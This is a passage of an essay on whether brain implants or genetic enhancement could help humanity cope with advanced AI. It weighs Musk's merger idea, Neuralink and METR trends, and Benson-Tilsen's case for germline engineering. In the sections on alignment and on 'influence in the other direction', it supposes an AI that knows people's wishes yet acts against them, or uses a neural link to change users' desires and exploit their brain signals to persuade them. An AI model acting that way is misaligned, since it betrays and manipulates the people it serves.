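Kitamura's result follows from assumptions he doesn't test against data. His model is still useful for thinking about Musk's expectation that most of a merged person's intelligence would be digital. Such a person might perform as well as an AI, but only because an AI was doing most of the thinking.

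One reply is that a person doesn't have to match the machine, only tell it what to do. This is a good reply, but it abandons the goal of parity with AI and makes bandwidth less important. An hour of ordinary speech contains about 9,600 words, which is enough for detailed instructions. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both sides share a language, a history and a situation. An AI that knew its user well would therefore need fewer words. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed person who asks a robot for a sip of beer and leaves it to work out the movements.

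A faster link might help people convey wishes that are hard to put into words. But people often haven't decided what they want, especially about something as large as the future of humanity, and an implant cannot transmit a preference that its user hasn't yet formed.

### Why a faster link does not align an AI

Even a perfect implant would not ensure that an AI is safe, because an AI can know exactly what people want and still do something else, just as a dishonest accountant can understand a client's wishes and act against them.

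In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, remarked of merging with AI that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. The remark doesn't show that surgery would fail, but it suggests that the mistake could lie in the design of the AI. Russell proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which start out uncertain about what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence. Such a machine would have a reason to take account of people's wishes even if they arrived slowly, but a faster connection would not give that reason to a machine with some other fixed goal.

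Musk's comparison with the cortex, which serves the simpler limbic system, is meant to fill this gap. But the cortex can also override limbic urges, as when people diet or take vows of celibacy. When people take drugs to suppress their appetite, the more intelligent layer changes the urges of the simpler one. People would have to fear that an AI connected to their brains would change what they want in the same way. The two layers also evolved together in one body and die together if it dies. An AI built by a company and running in a data centre doesn't share that history or dependence, and a fast connection would not provide them.

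A supporter who said that merging removes the problem, because the AI would no longer be a separate agent with its own goals, would be assuming that the human part stays in charge, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Competition would also make it harder to keep the human in charge. Zheng and Meister note that StarCraft tournaments let machines play people only if the organisers slow the machines to a human rate of action. Companies and armies have no such rule, so if one had an AI that waited for a person to approve each step, a rival that removed the person would act sooner. Zheng and Meister compare people among much faster machines to snails on a highway. A link a hundred times faster would shorten the wait, but it wouldn't make the person's approval more useful to the machine.

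This objection defeats the safety argument because it holds even if the engineering succeeds completely. It does not defeat Musk's more modest claim of 2026, that a faster link would help an AI that is already friendly. Such a link would be convenient, but the safety would have come from whoever made the AI friendly.

### Influence in the other direction

A link to an unfriendly AI could do harm. Merging requires writing to the brain as well as reading from it, and a channel that lets an AI supply knowledge or sensations might also let it change moods, desires or decisions. *Superintelligence Superintimate (2026)*, an essay published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that careless use of AI with neural interfaces could lead people to "forfeit sovereignty over the mind". Kitamura treats this as a problem of consent, because once an outside machine takes part in a decision,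 it is hard to tell whether the decision is still the user's own.

An implant that only reads brain activity would carry less risk, but it could still expose its user. Jiang describes signals of attention, fatigue, emotion and choices a person has not yet made. An AI trying to persuade someone could use these signals to see which approach was working before the person spoke.

Engineers could reduce these risks by processing signals on the device, restricting what it can write to the brain and giving the user a physical off switch. Each of these measures would also make the implant less like a merger with AI. McConaghy's co-brain, which eventually does nearly all of its owner's thinking, could hardly work under such restrictions. A person would need to know whether an AI was trustworthy before connecting, because the access that might let it help most would also let it do the most damage.

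### Whether the person would survive

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive merging with AI. Many supporters of merging think of the mind as a pattern of information, like a program, that could move from neurons to chips and remain the same person. Schneider argues that this view is less reassuring than they suppose. A radical enhancement changes the pattern, so its supporters need to explain how much change a person can survive. They also need to explain what happens if a machine runs someone's pattern while the original is still alive, since the two could not both be that person. Nobody knows whether a silicon replacement would be conscious. Someone who merged gradually might therefore die in the process and leave behind a different being, or one with no experience.

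McConaghy thinks identity would carry over, as a bicycle becomes part of its rider. A person can learn a language or have a brain injury and still be the same person, so change alone does not end identity. But a cyclist can get off the bicycle, while someone whose biological brain has stopped contributing has nothing to go back to. Schneider's argument applies mainly to the all-silicon future McConaghy describes and has little bearing on an implant that controls a cursor. If she is right, that future might contain very capable minds, but the people who chose it might not have survived.

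### Implants and AI since 2024

Musk's plan also depends on implants arriving in time. Neuralink reported in May 2024 that Noland Arbaugh had reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and had since improved to 8.0. The October 2026 record of 11.32, about 29 months later, is 42% higher than 8.0. At that pace the rate doubles roughly every five years, or about every two years if measured from Arbaugh's first session.

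The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

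These trends measure different things, and doubling an AI's time horizon does not mean doubling its intelligence. The cursor test may also understate Neuralink's progress, because the person rather than the implant may now be limiting the speed, as Zheng and Meister would predict. Speech implants have improved more clearly, mainly in accuracy. Even so, reaching 1,000 bits per second would take about 13 years at the faster of the two cursor trends and 31 at the slower one, assuming the brain itself imposed no limit. The AI trend would produce more than forty doublings in those 13 years, which is far too many to extrapolate with confidence.

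Use by healthy people would come later still, since Musk wants years of experience with patients first. A long slowdown in AI development could give implants time to catch up, and very capable AI could speed up the research needed to build them. But if people need such an AI to design their implants, something else will have to keep it safe until the implants are ready.

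## Why advocates of genetic enhancement rank implants lower

Musk wants implants so that people can keep pace with AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade researching alignment, instead wants to produce people far more capable than anyone alive, who could work out how to make AI safe or find another way to deal with the risk. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares ways of producing such people and ranks genetic methods well above implants.

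Benson-Tilsen thinks that handling powerful AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that are too hard for today's population to solve in the few decades available. He therefore hopes for many people about seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so this means an IQ of about 205, far above what the tests can measure reliably. Roughly one person in a trillion would be at that level, so probably nobody alive is.

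Raising average IQ cheaply would not meet this goal. In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen made his case to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. A commenter replied that a charity, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen called that fantastic if true, but removing lead can't raise IQ any further once the lead is gone, and he thinks humanity especially needs more people at the very top of the range.

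### Benson-Tilsen's ranking

| Method | What Benson-Tilsen expects | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BCI | "weaksauce" (feeble) | Nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals |
| Link between two people's brains | Worth trying, gain unclear | It may add little to conversation |
| Prosthetic connectivity, linking parts of one brain | Possibly a major effect | It needs over a million connections, and electrodes kill neurons |
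| Gene editing in adult brains | 2 to 3 SDs at the very most | Edits must reach the cells of a brain that has already developed |
| Germline engineering, making a child from a cell with a chosen genome | "the way that will work" | The cell needs the right epigenetic state |

He also gives his own summary table but says he made up all its numbers, so the ranking is only as reliable as his arguments for it.

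One of those arguments is that if a simple change could improve brains without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Benson-Tilsen sees several ways around this. Engineers have materials that evolution lacked, such as metal wire, and modern people can feed a brain that burns more energy. Geneticists could also select for intelligence much more strongly than nature did.

Implants and genetic methods could both get around evolution in these ways, but researchers already have data on the results only for genetic methods. Billions of people carry different combinations of genes, and researchers can measure how well they think. Someone designing an implant or a drug has to guess what would help and then try it. Benson-Tilsen points out that a trial on chimpanzees might show that they got better at fishing for termites, but researchers could learn little from that about whether a person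 would have more original ideas.

### What a computer could add to a brain

He objects to ordinary BCIs because programmers don't know how to transform neural signals in ways a mind would find useful. In *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), he looks for exceptions. Reading signals out of the brain saves a person the effort of moving, but he mostly doesn't see how that would make anyone much more intelligent. Writing signals in could give someone a sense of compass direction or infrared vision, but augmented-reality glasses could do nearly the same without surgery.

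He is more interested in a device that would read a group of neurons, use machine learning to predict their activity up to five seconds ahead, and feed the predictions back into the brain. This might work like a more powerful cerebellum, the region that helps coordinate movement. An implant could also feed in data that would look like static if shown on a screen, such as the internal activity of a capable neural network, and the brain might learn to use it.

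"Weaksauce" is therefore a judgement that nobody has a convincing design, not a result from trials.

### Wiring the brain to itself

Prosthetic connectivity avoids the programming problem. One set of electrodes would detect neurons firing in one part of the brain, and another set would stimulate neurons somewhere else in response. The hardware would only pass signals along, and the brain would learn what to do with them.

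The idea comes from anatomy. White matter, the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but about half of a human's. These fibres are bulky and use a lot of energy, so humans would hardly have evolved so many unless long-distance communication mattered for thinking. Benson-Tilsen believes wires could carry the same signals in less space.

A variant would connect brain areas that normally have little contact. Signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and abstract thought, could go to the visual cortex, so that it could look for patterns in thoughts as it does in images. This might need only tens of thousands of connections. Benson-Tilsen calls all of it "pure speculation".

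Benson-Tilsen thinks that improving problem-solving substantially by adding to the brain's general connectivity would probably take more than a million new connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's device has a little over 1,000 electrodes, so it falls short by a factor of nearly a thousand. By comparison, the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, has over 200 million fibres.

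More electrodes also kill more neurons. The *butcher number* is how many neurons an electrode kills for each one it records, and Benson-Tilsen puts it above one for current electrodes. At two, a million connections would kill two million of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex, or one in 8,000. He worries about losses of around 0.1%, which a million connections would cause only at a butcher number of 16. The damage from a million connections therefore looks less serious than the name suggests, though the dead neurons would be close to the electrodes, where the device needs living ones. The damage would be a much bigger problem with tens of millions of connections.

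Electrodes also can't reproduce everything a natural connection does. A receiving neuron often sends back signals that regulate the sender, and the brain may need this feedback to learn. More wiring might not help either, since the brain may already have all the long-range connections it can use.

Linking two people's brains might take about a hundredth as many connections, close to the number implants offer now, so Benson-Tilsen thinks it is worth trying. Two linked people could exchange signals faster than they can talk, but he isn't sure this would make them much better at philosophy.

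### How many IQ points selection could add

Genetic methods rely on a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen's calculations use a score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ. According to PGS Catalog's *Polygenic Score (PGS) ID* (2023), the score combines about 6.7 million variants and predicts results on a verbal and numerical reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

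The correlation between a score and IQ is the square root of the share of variation the score explains. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so

IQ gain in SDs = 0.35 × gain on the score in SDs

Benson-Tilsen rounds 0.35 down to a third. Selection that raised the score by ten SDs would then raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

That would be an enormous gain, but it is less than half of the seven SDs he wants. Reaching seven with the same score would take about 20 SDs of selection, unless the parents were already far above average. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up in genomes unlike any that has existed, whereas researchers fit these scores to living people, almost all of whom are within four SDs of the average.

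Choosing among IVF embryos, which companies already offer for disease risk, is a much weaker form of selection. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do, so the spread of their scores is only about 0.71 of the spread in the population. The expected gain from picking the best of ten is

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

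Even this is too high, because scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Some of their accuracy in the wider population comes from family circumstances that correlate with certain genes. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical geneticist's essay, cites a score that explained 4.9% of the variation in IQ within families, which gives about 3.6 points in the formula above. The essay also simulated the best score that current methods could ever produce, which would explain 14%. The gain was 6 points, less than the average difference of 8 points between one person's results on tests taken 30 days apart.

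Scores have since come close to that ceiling. One of the newest, a commercial product, explains about 16% of the variation in results on a UK Biobank reasoning test, and its correlation within families is about 0.36. This implies a gain of about 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos, or about 7 after correcting for the unreliability of such a short test. The company has kept part of its method secret, so other scientists can't fully check the score.

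Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain, and a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to double the gain from ten. Many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and some of those fail to implant or miscarry. An older estimate in Branwen's *Embryo selection* accounts for these losses and puts the gain at only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points for two groups of IVF patients.

### Making the cell

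Benson-Tilsen is counting on methods that would apply much stronger selection before an embryo exists, because he doesn't expect embryo selection to produce the people he wants. In iterated meiotic selection, scientists would make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes to form eggs and sperm. They would keep the cells with the best scores, combine them and repeat the process. He estimates that this could supply more than ten standard deviations of selection in a few months for very roughly $100,000, but nobody has developed the cells it requires, which must be able to go through meiosis and then keep growing in a dish. Scientists might instead edit many variants directly or assemble a genome from selected chromosomes.

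Even with the right genome, an engineered cell would need the right epigenetic state to develop into a healthy child. This state consists of chemical marks, like those carried by eggs and sperm, that affect which genes are active. Scientists don't fully understand what state the cell would need or how to produce it. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), Benson-Tilsen identifies this as the bottleneck, rather than polygenic scores or making the genome. No child has been born from such a cell, so the phrase "the way that will work" is a forecast.

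Adult gene editing would avoid the epigenetic step and the wait for a child to grow up. But the edits would have to reach a great many brain cells without damaging their DNA, and some of the relevant genes act only in childhood. Still, Benson-Tilsen's ceiling of 2 to 3 SDs for adults is close to the 3.3 SDs in his germline example. If someone solved the delivery problem, adult editing might do more about AI risk than germline editing because its recipients could start work sooner.

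### The time children take to grow up

Implants have two advantages over germline engineering that don't depend on how much they raise intelligence. An adult can consent to one, and engineers can improve the next version after seeing how the last one performed. Benson-Tilsen admits in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026) that parents' genetic choices can't help anyone already alive and are harder to improve by trial and error.

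The delay is a serious problem if powerful AI is close. A commenter on *New cause area* said that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen replied that it might take 15 to 20, since he thinks the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions by about age 20. He has also said that a research effort costing around a billion dollars could make very high intelligence available to parents within several years. If such an effort began in 2027 and took five years, his estimate implies that the first children would become active researchers between about 2047 and 2052.

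Benson-Tilsen replies that it makes no sense to be more than 80% sure that AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) will arrive within 15 years. If AGI is that close, he thinks the main hope is a pause, which he calls the top priority. But he argues that a pause would only delay AGI, and that humanity would still need "an out". Even if AGI is more likely than not within 15 years, he estimates that having much smarter people in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about one percentage point. For that to be right, they would have to prevent about a tenth of a percentage point of risk in each of those ten years.

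Benson-Tilsen also thinks enhancement could help before any of the children grow up, by showing that humanity doesn't need to risk everything on AGI. Commenters doubted this. One wrote that people are trying to build AGI because they think they can, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. Another thought society would still pursue AGI if it could be reached first. Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain about this. His critics have the stronger argument, because a company racing its rivals is unlikely to stop for the sake of researchers who might be ready around 2050.

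His case therefore depends on either slow AI progress or a long pause, because germline engineering would otherwise come too late, however well it worked.

Implants would probably come too late as well. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argued that no enhancement on offer would let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI would go on improving while brains stayed much the same. An implant would have to help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. This supports Benson-Tilsen's goal over Musk's, but it also favours whichever method can help adults soonest.

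Other critics are more worried about what would happen if germline engineering succeeded. One predicted that a country that adopted it would come to regard a neighbour that banned it as inferior. Another remarked that children whose rich, driven parents had taught them they were superior might have "alignment problems" too. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, widely available and free of coercion, and to develop first in a liberal democracy. He isn't certain that smarter people would reduce AI risk, and has written an essay on how they might increase it.

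### Support for the ranking, and dissent

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen became a recommender for a grant round on human enhancement run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give out $2–4 million. Recommenders advise on grants but can't award them alone. In his post about the round, he called brain interfaces interesting but said he didn't know how to speed them up. He thought Neuralink was on a good commercial path, but he couldn't see how it would reach far more connections, or how an interface would raise intelligence much. He added that a faster method than genetics "would be nice" if he could find one likely to work.

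Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the dangers of superhuman AI, also favour making humans smarter. Their web page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* argues that people come "pre-aligned", since they share basic motives and can often tell who among them is kind. It suggests that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough, a lower bar than one in a trillion.

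The page's reading list has seven entries on germline methods and one on implants, which it describes as "speculations". Benson-Tilsen wrote four of the ten entries, including the one on implants, so the list supports the ranking less than it seems to. He also spent much of his alignment career at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

Benson-Tilsen also has a stake in the outcome. He promotes reproductive genetics through the Berkeley Genomics Project, has asked for donations to it, and publicised the Reproductive Frontiers Summits of 2025 and 2026. He says he is not a trained biologist and has offered to pay experts to criticise his technical claims.

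Some forum writers rank implants higher. *We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 post that Shulman was answering, called BCIs one of the most underrepresented ways to work on AI safety. Its author expected AGI in three to four years, which would rule out any plan that relies on children. *Biological superintelligence* lists implants alongside genetic engineering and brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software). It argues that minds built like human ones would avoid the alignment problem if they came before AGI. A commenter replied that neither good implants nor altered embryos were likely to arrive in time.

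Supporters of implants can also argue that today's electrode counts are a poor guide to what is possible. Companies design their devices to restore movement and speech, which takes at most a few thousand channels, so they have had little reason to aim for a million. But a million-channel device would carry far more data and give off more heat, and it might need cables or cooling pipes through the skull, which few healthy people would accept. Benson-Tilsen has asked to hear from anyone with a promising way to add connections while killing fewer neurons. He suggests transplanting neurons to connect the electrodes to the brain.
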